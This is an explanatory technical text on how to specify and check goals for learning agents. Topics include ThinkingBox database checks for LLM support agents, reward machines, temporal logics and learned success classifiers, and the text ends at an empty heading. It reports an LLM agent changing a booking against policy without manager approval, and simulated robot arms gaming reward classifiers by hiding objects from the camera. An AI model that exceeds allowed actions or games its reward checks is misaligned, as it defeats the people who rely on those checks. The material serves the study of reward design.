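Software agents avoid the measurement problem when their task is to change records, because a program can read the records exactly. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system released in 2026, tests language models that act as support agents. A model talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change bookings, tickets and payments. Every attempt starts from the same records, so the final records show what that attempt changed.

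Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain the request and the ticket must be marked as solved, with the correct resolution. An agent fails if it only tells the customer that the request has been added. The order of its tool calls usually doesn't matter, because requiring one order would reject other valid ways to do the job.

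The post shows two ways to write the check. One looks up the relevant fields and confirms their values. The other hashes the whole database, producing a short code that changes if any record changes, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. If the agent adds the request but also refunds the customer by mistake, the field check passes and the hash comparison fails. In the robot tasks' terms, the hash comparison uses a φ that keeps every record and a tolerance of zero. It catches unwanted changes that the test's author did not anticipate, but it also rejects harmless differences from the expected records.

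Some requirements can't be checked in the database. For example, the agent should tell the traveller that the quiet room is subject to availability, which it can phrase in many ways. Microsoft therefore asks another language model a narrow yes-or-no question about the reply. The result of that part of the test depends on the judging model rather than on a written rule.

Microsoft then used the check as a reward. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

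PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's training post on Hugging Face, gives the results for the whole benchmark of 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model became much more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but it did not solve a wider range of tasks. Microsoft's researchers suggest that training shifted the model toward approaches that work repeatedly and away from some rarer ones.

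The researchers trained on 187 tasks that the original model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Their algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when a binary check gives every attempt the same reward. A task that the model always fails is as uninformative as the bit-flipping problem was without relabelling.

It is less clear whether the improvement extends to new domains. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's post described the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, while the documentation for the training code described new tasks from the same domains. Microsoft has not published the 187 tasks, so outsiders cannot check how similar they are to the benchmark.

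## Goals about order, duration and what to avoid

Some goals depend on how the robot reaches the final state. Suppose it must hold a cup up to a barcode scanner (A), then put it on a plate (B), and never carry it over a laptop (C). Scanning leaves no mark on the cup, so a run that skipped the scanner can end in exactly the same state as one that used it, and a test of the final state would accept both. The goal set for this task therefore consists of whole trajectories.

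### Why the current state is not enough

Rewarding the visit to the scanner as well does not ensure that the arm goes there before the plate. For example, three positions could lie in a row, with the plate on the left, the cup's starting point in the middle and the scanner on the right. If the arm gets a reward of 1 each time the cup arrives at either end, going to the scanner and then to the plate earns 1 on the first move and 1 on the third. Going to the plate first or visiting the scanner twice earns exactly the same.

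Changing the reward values does not help if the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) note in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* that with such a reward and no time limit, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. If that policy moves the cup right from the middle, the cup never reaches the plate, and if it moves the cup left, the cup never reaches the scanner. So whatever the rewards are, at least one optimal policy fails the task. To succeed, the arm has to move right the first time it is in the middle and left the second time, which requires memory.

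### A machine that remembers progress

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the memory with a device they first proposed in 2018. A *reward machine* is a small automaton, meaning a finite list of internal states with rules for moving between them. After each step, a *labelling function* reports which relevant events have just occurred. The machine then changes state and outputs a reward. The machine for the scanner task has two working states and two end states:

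| Machine state | Event on this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (not yet scanned) | C | Failed, episode ends | 0 |
| u₀ | A | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (scanned) | C | Failed, episode ends | 0 |
| u₁ | B | Done, episode ends | 1 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The policy receives both the ordinary state s and the machine state u, so in the middle position it can move right in u₀ and left in u₁. The reward is again Markovian over the pairs (s, u), so standard algorithms such as Q-learning work unchanged. The problem is larger, however, because two machine states turn 10,000 ordinary states into 20,000 pairs.

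To write out the table, the designer must settle points that the English sentence leaves open. In this machine, a visit to the plate before the scan has no effect. If an early visit should count as a failure, u₀ needs a rule that sends B to "failed". The "never" condition also applies only until the machine stops, so the arm may sweep over the laptop once the cup is on the plate. The final reward is discounted, so the machine has the same trade-off between speed and risk as any other arrival reward.

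A machine can measure duration by counting. To require that the cup stay on the plate for ten steps in a row, the designer replaces the move to "done" with a chain of ten states and sends the machine back to the start of the chain whenever the cup leaves the plate. The machine can only count up to a limit fixed in advance, because it has finitely many states. For example, it could not check that a robot has put back as many cups as it took out if the number of cups is unlimited.

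The learning algorithm has access to the rules, which lets it reuse experience. If the robot puts the cup on the plate before scanning it, the algorithm can also process that step as if the machine had been in u₁, where the step would have earned a reward of 1. This is much like hindsight relabelling, with the machine state in place of the goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of values still converges to an optimal policy when it uses these extra experiences, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their variant that trains a separate policy for each move between machine states has no such guarantee. In their example of a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office, the coffee policy takes the robot to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

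### What a state-based reward can express

The scanner task is one case of a general limit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three definitions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which could put reaching the goal safely within 30 steps above reaching only a halfway point within 20

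They prove that under each definition, some tasks have no Markovian reward that captures them. One such task requires the agent to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, but lets it choose the direction.

Their simplest example of the problem has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Imagine a two-armed robot that has to move a cup and then a plate, using each arm once in either order. If the state records only which object comes next, the reward consists of four numbers: c_L and c_R for moving the cup with the left or right arm, and p_L and p_R for the plate. Whatever these numbers are,

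(c_L + γp_R) + (c_R + γp_L) = (c_L + γp_L) + (c_R + γp_R)

The left side is the total return of the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the total for the two plans that use the same arm twice. The totals are equal, so the acceptable plans cannot both have higher returns than both of the others.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

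1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknowns.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every other policy from step 1 to fall short of them by at least ε.
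4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, output them. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

For the two-armed robot, the equation above rules out any positive ε. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs a finite environment with known transition probabilities. This is a serious restriction, because a reward that works in one environment may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

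They also tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward.

### Enlarging the state

The usual reply is that the state was too small. If the state of the two-armed robot also records which arm moved the cup, the designer can reward the robot for using the other arm for the plate. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the two-state example in the same way, by constructing a richer state.

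*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a designer's preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity, then every history h has a utility u(h). The reward for each step is the utility after the step minus the utility before it. This reward always exists when the axioms hold, but computing it may require remembering the entire history.

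For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues prove that one more axiom is both necessary and sufficient. Let t be a step and let X and Y be two ways in which the history could continue after it. There must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

u(t followed by X) − u(t followed by Y) = γ(t) · (u(X) − u(Y))

An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. The two-armed task violates this axiom because the better arm for moving the plate is whichever one did not move the cup.

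Remembering everything would restore the axiom, but an agent would almost never see the same history twice and could learn little from any one of them. With four actions, there are about a trillion possible action sequences of length 20. Reward machines are practical because they keep only what the task needs, which for the scanner task is a single bit. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove say in *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on the problem, that finding a small memory by hand takes "considerable cleverness", and they offer an algorithm that finds one automatically from a formula.

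Another option is to keep the same state and use several rewards instead of one. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. For the two-armed robot, one reward could count uses of the left arm and another uses of the right, and the goal would require that neither total be zero. But a standard algorithm maximises a single number, and Bowling and colleagues point out that objectives with several rewards like these break at least one of their axioms.

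### Writing the goal as a formula

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. Its basic statements are events such as A, B and C, each true or false at every step. Formulas combine them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and three operators for time:

- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step
- G φ ("always"): φ is true from now on
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that

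The scanner task becomes

¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B))

which means that the cup avoids the laptop until it reaches the scanner, and from there avoids the laptop until it reaches the plate. The formula F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C is stricter, since it forbids the laptop even after the cup has reached the plate. No finite run can confirm that formula if the robot keeps operating, though a single touch of the laptop refutes it.

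Software can translate a formula into an automaton. Brafman and colleagues do this for formulas about finite runs, in a richer logic that also covers procedures with loops. Their examples include a robot that must get permission each time before entering a restricted area. The method yields the smallest enlarged decision process that gives the same rewards. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but Brafman and colleagues say the size is usually manageable.

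In a goal-conditioned agent, the formula can replace the goal g. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 simulated environments to test whether agents can satisfy formulas they were not trained on. Some of the tested methods give the policy an encoding of the sequence of subgoals. Another gives it only the current subgoal and works through the formula one subgoal at a time.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that LTL and Markovian rewards can each express some orderings of policies that the other cannot. A single LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot rank three delivered cups above two and two above one, but a reward of 1 per cup can.

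### Measuring how well a run satisfies a formula

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends these ideas to measured quantities and clock time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the gripper is less than 0.25 m above the table", and its operators have time limits. F[0,10] means "at some point in the next 10 seconds", and G[0,5] means "throughout the next 5 seconds", so STL can express goals about duration without a chain of counting states.

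Each STL formula also has a *satisfaction margin*, which the literature calls robustness. Wan and colleagues illustrate it with the requirement that the gripper close within 0.25 m of the table. If it closes at height h, the margin is 0.25 − h:

| Height at closing | Margin | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.10 m | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.20 m | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.30 m | −0.05 | No |

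The sign of the margin shows whether the requirement is met, and its size is the distance to the boundary between passing and failing. As with other distance rewards, an agent that maximises the margin will close the gripper as low as it can, even though anywhere below 0.25 m satisfies the requirement.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) lists the rules for combining margins in longer formulas: "and" takes the smallest margin of its parts, "always" takes the smallest over time, and "eventually" takes the largest over time. Suppose the cup must come within 0.05 m of the scanner at some point and within 0.05 m of the plate at some point, in either order, and must always stay at least 0.10 m from the laptop.

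| Run | Closest to scanner | Closest to plate | Closest to laptop | Three margins | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 0.90 m | 0.30 m | −0.35, −0.85, 0.20 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.02 m | 0.90 m | 0.30 m | 0.03, −0.85, 0.20 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 m | 0.80 m | 0.12 m | −0.35, −0.75, 0.02 | −0.75 |

Run 2 reaches the scanner and gets no credit for it, because the minimum depends only on the worst condition. Run 3 misses the scanner and almost touches the laptop, but it scores highest because it comes 10 cm closer to the plate. The choice of units also matters, as it does with a shared tolerance for position and tilt, because it helps determine which condition counts as the worst.

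The margin of a run is also unknown until the run ends. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles this by computing an interval that must contain the final value. If the gripper has to come within 0.25 m of the table at some point and has so far come no closer than 0.30 m, the final margin will be at least −0.05 and at most 0.25, which it would reach if the gripper touched the table.

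### Learning from temporal goals

Meng and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters. Their method, TGPO, breaks an STL formula into places to reach and places to avoid, then assigns a time to each place to reach. For example, "reach A and reach B within 160 steps" might become "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". During training, TGPO tries many schedules and favours those with high values under the agent's value function. The policy receives the schedule, the current time, and flags that record its progress and any violations. The reward includes closeness to the current subgoal, bonuses for reaching each subgoal and completing the task, a penalty for entering a forbidden region, and the satisfaction margin at the end.

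TGPO was trained on ten formulas in each of five simulated environments, with seven training runs per formula. It succeeded in 86.46% of attempts with a quadrotor drone and 61.57% with a four-legged robot, while most of the competing methods stayed below 10% on both. The competing methods were scored on the best of ten attempts from each starting state, and TGPO on a single attempt. For a point moving on a plane, TGPO was only slightly ahead of the best competitor, at 87.53% to 84.11%.

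On the same simple environment, Meng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Reward | Memory available to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | Time and flags | 11.73% |
| Margin and avoidance penalty | Time and flags | 46.85% |
| Margin, penalty and distance to subgoal | Time and flags | 84.59% |
| Margin, penalty and distance to subgoal | Time only | 47.51% |
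| Margin, penalty and distance to subgoal | None | 11.43% |
| Full method | Full | 88.99% |

The margin alone is a poor training signal here, even though it measures exactly what the designer wants. A good reward fails just as badly when the policy has no memory. With the extra terms, a policy that maximises the weighted sum may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, so it matters that the success rates refer to the original formula and not to the training reward. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It may also work poorly on formulas that contain "or" or that require something to keep recurring forever.

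### What the sensors have to get right

A designer can prove a good deal about a temporal specification before training. The automaton that Brafman and colleagues construct accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, and a designer can read a small automaton line by line. But these checks cover only sequences of labels. The labelling function determines whether the label "A" means that the cup was really at the scanner, and in most of this research that function reads the exact state of a simulator. Wan and colleagues describe SafeManip, a system that checks recorded simulator runs against temporal safety rules, and leave the perception needed for a physical robot to future work.

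Memory makes labelling errors more damaging. A single-state test is evaluated again at each step, so an error on one step doesn't carry over to the next. But if A is wrongly detected once, the reward machine moves to u₁ and stays there, and the robot can then collect the full reward without scanning the cup. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

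Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replace the single machine state with probabilities over all of them. Suppose a detector fires 95% of the time when the cup is at the scanner and 1% of the time when it is not, and the chance of being there on a given step is 2%. When the detector fires, the probability that the cup is really there is

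(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.66

so the agent should put only about two-thirds of its belief on u₁. The method of Parac and colleagues also learns the machine itself from noisy recordings, giving less weight to uncertain ones. It performed about as well as handwritten machines and better than a recurrent neural network, a type of network that has to learn for itself what to remember.

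Satisfaction margins allow a similar correction. Wan and colleagues describe a method in which engineers compare a system's predictions with known outcomes on a set of test runs and record the errors. If 95% of the errors in gripper height are at most 0.03 m, a predicted height of 0.20 m gives a margin between 0.02 and 0.08, so the requirement is probably met. A predicted height of 0.23 m gives a margin between −0.01 and 0.05, so the requirement may or may not be met. The 95% figure holds only if new runs resemble the test runs. Training a policy to maximise the margin breaks that condition because it makes runs where sensor errors inflate the margin more common.

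## Success classifiers learned from examples

A goal like "the cloth lies smoothly over the box" is hard to write as a test on camera images, but a person can recognise the result and photograph it, even without knowing how a robot could achieve it. To build a success classifier, the designer collects such photographs as examples of success, adds other states as negative examples, and trains a network to tell the two apart. The network's output for a new state serves as the reward.

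Each set of examples defines a single goal, so an agent with many goals needs either a separate classifier for each goal or one classifier that also takes the goal as input.

### What the best possible classifier computes

Let p_success(s) be the frequency of state s among the success examples and p_negative(s) its frequency among the negatives. The classifier outputs a number D(s) between 0 and 1. Standard training draws equally from both sets and maximises log D(s) on successes and log(1 − D(s)) on negatives. A single state contributes

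p_success(s) · log D(s) + p_negative(s) · log(1 − D(s))

The derivative with respect to D(s) is zero when p_success(s)/D(s) = p_negative(s)/(1 − D(s)), which gives

D(s) = p_success(s) / (p_success(s) + p_negative(s))

The goal set does not appear in this formula. Even with unlimited data, the classifier only compares two frequencies, and the designer determines one of them by choosing the negatives. Suppose 80% of the success photographs show a cup at the centre of a plate and 20% show it near the edge. The negatives could come from an untrained robot, or from a later version that usually leaves the cup near the edge:

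| State | Share of successes | Share of negatives, untrained robot | D | Share of negatives, later robot | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at the centre of the plate | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cup near the edge of the plate | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Cup on the table | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

A cup near the edge is on the plate in both cases, but its score falls from 0.83 to 0.22. An upside-down cup on the plate appears in neither set, so the formula gives 0/0, and the score depends entirely on how the network generalises from other images.

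The designer can turn D into a reward in several ways. Applying a threshold to D gives a reward of 1 or 0. The logarithm, log D, often rises gradually as the scene gets closer to the examples, which gives the agent some guidance. But log D is never positive, so it works like a step penalty, and the agent may gain by ending the episode early. Another common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent may gain by making the episode last longer.

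### Rare successes and false positives

The simplest approach is to train the classifier once, before reinforcement learning starts, and then leave it unchanged. Suppose it accepts 95% of successes and only 2% of failures, and that 1% of the robot's early attempts succeed. In 10,000 attempts:

| | Attempts | Accepted by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 95 |
| Failures | 9,900 | 198 |

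Of the 293 rewarded attempts, 95 (32%) are real successes. If half of all attempts succeeded, about 98% of those rewarded by the same classifier would be real successes. The problem is therefore worst at the start of training, when successes are rare and the few rewarded attempts have the most influence on what the policy learns.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a success classifier when successes are rare. The classifier above is right about 98% of the 10,000 attempts, while one that rejects everything is right about 99%. For 90% of the rewarded attempts to be real successes, the classifier would have to accept no more than about 0.1% of failed attempts. To be 95% confident of this rate, a designer would need to test the classifier on about 3,000 failed attempts without a single false positive. The requirement is stricter if the classifier checks every image and ends the attempt at the first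 acceptance. With 100 images per attempt and independent errors, keeping the error rate at 2% per attempt requires a rate of about 0.02% per image.

These calculations also assume that the error rate stays fixed, but training makes the failures that the classifier accepts as successes more common, because they earn reward. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, give examples from simulated robots with reward models trained in advance on images. In a stacking task, the arm learned to block the camera's view of all the objects. In a lifting task, it kept collecting a high reward after dropping the object, because the gripper was out of view. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against a frozen reward model can raise the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures together.

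Accuracy on examples held out of training measures how often the classifier errs on states like those in the test set. It can reveal that the network has memorised its training images or cannot detect the relevant object, but it does not measure the error rate on states that the policy has not yet learned to reach.

### Using the policy's own states as negatives

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, deal with exploitation by retraining the classifier throughout. Their method, VICE, works as follows:

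1. Collect examples of success.
2. Run the current policy and record what it does.
3. Train the classifier to separate the examples from the recorded states.
4. Update the policy using the classifier's reward, then return to step 2.

If the policy finds a failure state that the classifier labels as a success, it visits that state more often. Those visits become negative examples for the classifier, which raises p_negative(s) and lowers the reward for that state.

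VICE's classifier takes the action as an input as well, and has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, which the algorithm already knows, and p_θ is the part that the network learns. The reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) = p_θ/π, this simplifies to

log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The first term is the learned evidence of success. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it encourages varied behaviour.

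The designer also chooses whether the agent should succeed at least once (an "ANY" query) or at every step (an "ALL" query). Fu and colleagues compared the two on a simulated running robot, with hand-written success probabilities. The average distance to the target was almost the same, at 1.35 for ANY and 1.33 for ALL, but the closest approach was 0.97 for ANY and 2.01 for ALL. Under an ANY query the agent needs to succeed only once, so it can be far from the target the rest of the time.

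Fu and colleagues then tested learned classifiers on three simulated tasks. The table gives the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

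The four-legged robot started 3 m from its goal, so the classifier trained only once barely helped. On two tasks, VICE did better than a reward based on the true success test, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. VICE's score was graded, so it could guide the robot before its first success.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

Ten thousand examples are too many to collect by hand for each new task. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) needed only 80 examples per task on a physical robot because they also had a person answer questions during training.

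At fixed intervals, the system shows the person the highest-scoring image since the last question, and the person says whether it shows a success. If so, the image joins the success examples. If not, nothing changes, because VICE already uses visited states as negatives.

Active learning systems often request labels for the examples on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well for success classifiers. A success classifier has to avoid false positives, but it does not have to be accurate everywhere. False positives can only occur among high-scoring states, which the policy is trying to reach.

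They also replaced VICE's original algorithm, which learned only from fresh experience and took millions of steps, with an off-policy algorithm that reuses old experience. To smooth the classifier, they used mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% negative image has a target of 0.7. Mixup helped greatly on two of three simulated tasks and hurt slightly on the third.

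On the physical robot, Singh and colleagues compared four versions, with ten test trials for each result:

| Task | Training time | Questions | Classifier trained once | Questions without VICE | VICE without questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into an empty slot on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

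A method with a true success rate of about 75% could succeed in all ten trials, but the gap between the first and last versions is too large to be chance. In the book task, the examples included books in different slots, and the robot usually chose the slot nearest to its starting position.

The questions help only if the image shows whether the task succeeded. If the arm hides the mug, the person may judge the result no better than the classifier. Someone also has to be available throughout training, and Singh and colleagues describe about 50 questions per run as a non-trivial burden.

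### When the negatives contain successes

VICE treats all of the policy's states as negatives. This is a reasonable approximation while nearly every attempt fails, but it becomes a problem as the policy improves. Suppose a share η of the policy's states are successes and that they look just like the examples. At a success state, p_negative(s) is then η · p_success(s), so

D(s) = 1/(1 + η) and log D(s) − log(1 − D(s)) = −log η

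The reward for a real success falls from 4.6 when η is 1% to 0.69 when it is 50%, and to 0 when every state is a success. This would do little harm with a perfect classifier, because failures would still score lower. But a network trained on a limited set of examples can also tell the two sets apart by irrelevant details such as the lighting, and then the policy's real successes receive little reward too.

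Xu and Denil observed this in a simulated lifting task. An ordinary classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those held out for testing.

Their remedy is *positive-unlabelled learning*. It treats the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture, with a share η of successes and 1 − η of failures. An average over the mixture is the weighted sum of the averages over its two parts. Writing E for an average, the failures' contribution to the training loss is therefore

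(1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)] = E_unlabelled[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_success[−log(1 − D)]

The right-hand side needs no labelled failures. Suppose a fraction η = 0.4 of the mixture is successes, and the classifier gives 0.9 to successes and 0.1 to failures. The penalty −log(1 − D) is 2.303 for a success and 0.105 for a failure, so its average over the mixture is 0.984. Subtracting 0.4 × 2.303 leaves 0.063, which is the failures' contribution, 0.6 × 0.105. With this correction, the best score for a state that occurs only as a success is 1, however often the policy succeeds.

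A large network can undermine the correction by memorising the examples. As D approaches 1 on them, the subtracted term grows without limit and the estimated penalty for failures turns negative, although a real penalty cannot be negative. Xu and Denil therefore keep the estimate from falling below a set bound.

Simulated robots learned from 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. All methods did well at walking. In the lifting task, the corrected classifier produced near-expert policies and learned faster than the ordinary one. In the stacking task, it outperformed the other methods by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance.

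The main difficulty is choosing η, because the true share of successes changes during training. Xu and Denil nevertheless fixed η at 0.5, as did *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the same loss to recorded data. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time and η is 0.5, the loss still treats many successes as failures. In the lifting experiments, the classifier tended to reject everything when η was low and accept everything when it was high. The correction also assumes that the policy's successes resemble the examples. If the examples mostly show centred cups and the robot mostly leaves cups near the edge, subtracting the examples does not remove the edge cups from the negatives.

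Xu and Denil also applied the method to false positives. They trained a second classifier to recognise states similar to those with known rewards, and set the reward to zero elsewhere. This stopped the arm from earning reward by moving its gripper out of view, and in the lifting task the policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest score from several reward models was less reliable, because all of them could be wrong about the same unfamiliar state. However, the filter may also reject a valid success that looks unlike anything in the data.

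### When every visited state scores zero

An accurate classifier can still give the agent nothing to learn from. If the robot has never brought the cup near the plate, a well-trained classifier can score every visited state close to 0, which makes the reward as sparse as one from a hand-coded success test. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MURAL* that common ways of softening the classifier, such as stopping its training early, may reward the agent for moving in the wrong direction.

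Their method takes account of how much the data reveal about each state. To score a state s, it would ideally do the following:

1. Add s to the training data as a success, retrain the classifier, and record the probability p₁ that it now gives to success.
2. Add s as a failure instead, retrain, and record the probability p₀ that it now gives to failure.
3. Set the reward to p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

If the negatives already include many states similar to s, labeling s a success barely changes the classifier, so p₁ stays low and p₀ is close to 1. If nothing in the data resembles s, the classifier can fit either label, so the reward is about 0.5.

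The result is exact when the classifier stores a separate estimate for every state. Let G be the number of times s appears in the success examples and N the number of times the policy has visited it. The first step gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), the second gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1), and the reward is

r(s) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

| State | G | N | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the examples, never visited | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
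| Not in the examples, visited 8 times | 0 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Not in the examples, visited 98 times | 0 | 98 | 0.01 |
| In 10 examples, never visited | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| In 10 examples, visited 10 times | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

In the first three rows, the reward is effectively a bonus for exploring new states. The last row shows that the reward for a success state still fades as the policy reaches it more often. A neural network gives the search some direction because it scores states that resemble the examples higher than equally new states that don't.

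Retraining a network twice for every state would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues use *meta-learning*, which trains a network to adapt quickly to a new example. One update per label is then enough to approximate the retrained classifiers.

They tested MURAL in simulation on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. It generally learned faster than VICE and often performed better at the end. In one comparison, VICE's agent got stuck at a point close to the goal in a straight line, while MURAL's agent found a way round. MURAL's agent had visited only about 70% of the states by the end, so it was not simply searching everywhere.

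MURAL rewards the agent for going to unfamiliar states, the opposite of what Xu and Denil's filter does, and withdraws the reward after repeated visits. This is useful in a maze, but on a physical robot some of those visits could cause damage.

### Predicting future success directly

These methods learn a reward and then use it to learn a value function. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines the two steps in a method called *recursive classification of examples*. Its classifier C(s, a) estimates whether the agent will succeed in the future, rather than whether the current state is a success. The classifier's odds, C/(1 − C), represent the discounted probability of success at a future step.

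Training uses two kinds of data. For a success example, the target is 1. For a recorded step, the algorithm first computes the odds w at the next state, then uses the target

γw/(1 + γw)

If the classifier gives the next state 0.2, then w = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With γ = 0.98, the odds for the current state should be 0.245, so the target is about 0.197. Repeated updates carry information backwards from the success examples, much as Q-learning does from rewarded steps. A related method, C-learning, uses similar updates to predict whether the agent will reach a particular goal state.

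Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, the expected updates are equivalent to ordinary value learning with the reward (1 − γ) · p(success | s), which the algorithm never has to compute. The agent therefore maximises the discounted time it spends in success states.

Recursive classification outperformed VICE, positive-unlabelled learning and several other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each task. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick an object from a bin, while none of the other methods made any progress on either task. It also learned from images to reach for objects of sizes not in the examples. But it performed poorly on harder image-based tasks, and its outputs were too poorly calibrated to be reliable probabilities of success.

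### What the examples leave open

Examples show which states count as successes, but not how likely each state is to be one. Eysenbach and colleagues express the missing information with Bayes' rule:

p(success | s) = p_user(s | success) · p_user(success) / p_user(s)

The examples provide only p_user(s | success), the mix of states among the user's successes. The probability also depends on p_user(s), how often the user was in each state overall. Suppose 80 photographs show an object put away on an eye-level shelf and 20 show one on a low shelf. The photographs would be the same whether the person succeeded on every attempt or needed 800 attempts to get the 80 photographs of the eye-level shelf.

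Learning methods fill the gap with an assumption, often that the person visited states as frequently as the robot does. If 10% of the robot's relevant data come from the eye-level shelf and 90% from the low one, the ratio is 80/10 for the first and 20/90 for the second. An object on the eye-level shelf then appears 36 times as likely to count as a success, though the person may have no preference and the robot may find that shelf harder to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a cautious alternative in which the robot plans for the worst possible p_user(s). This favours policies that reach many of the examples rather than only the easiest ones.

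A set of examples also does not specify which of their common features matter. If every photograph shows a white cup, an intact plate and a retracted gripper, the classifier may rely on any of these. More varied examples can show that the colour is irrelevant, but only negative examples with cracked plates or extended grippers can show that those conditions matter. Similarly, a hundred well-centred cups do not show how far off centre a cup may be, so the designer has to label some borderline cases.

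### Success classifiers in current robot training

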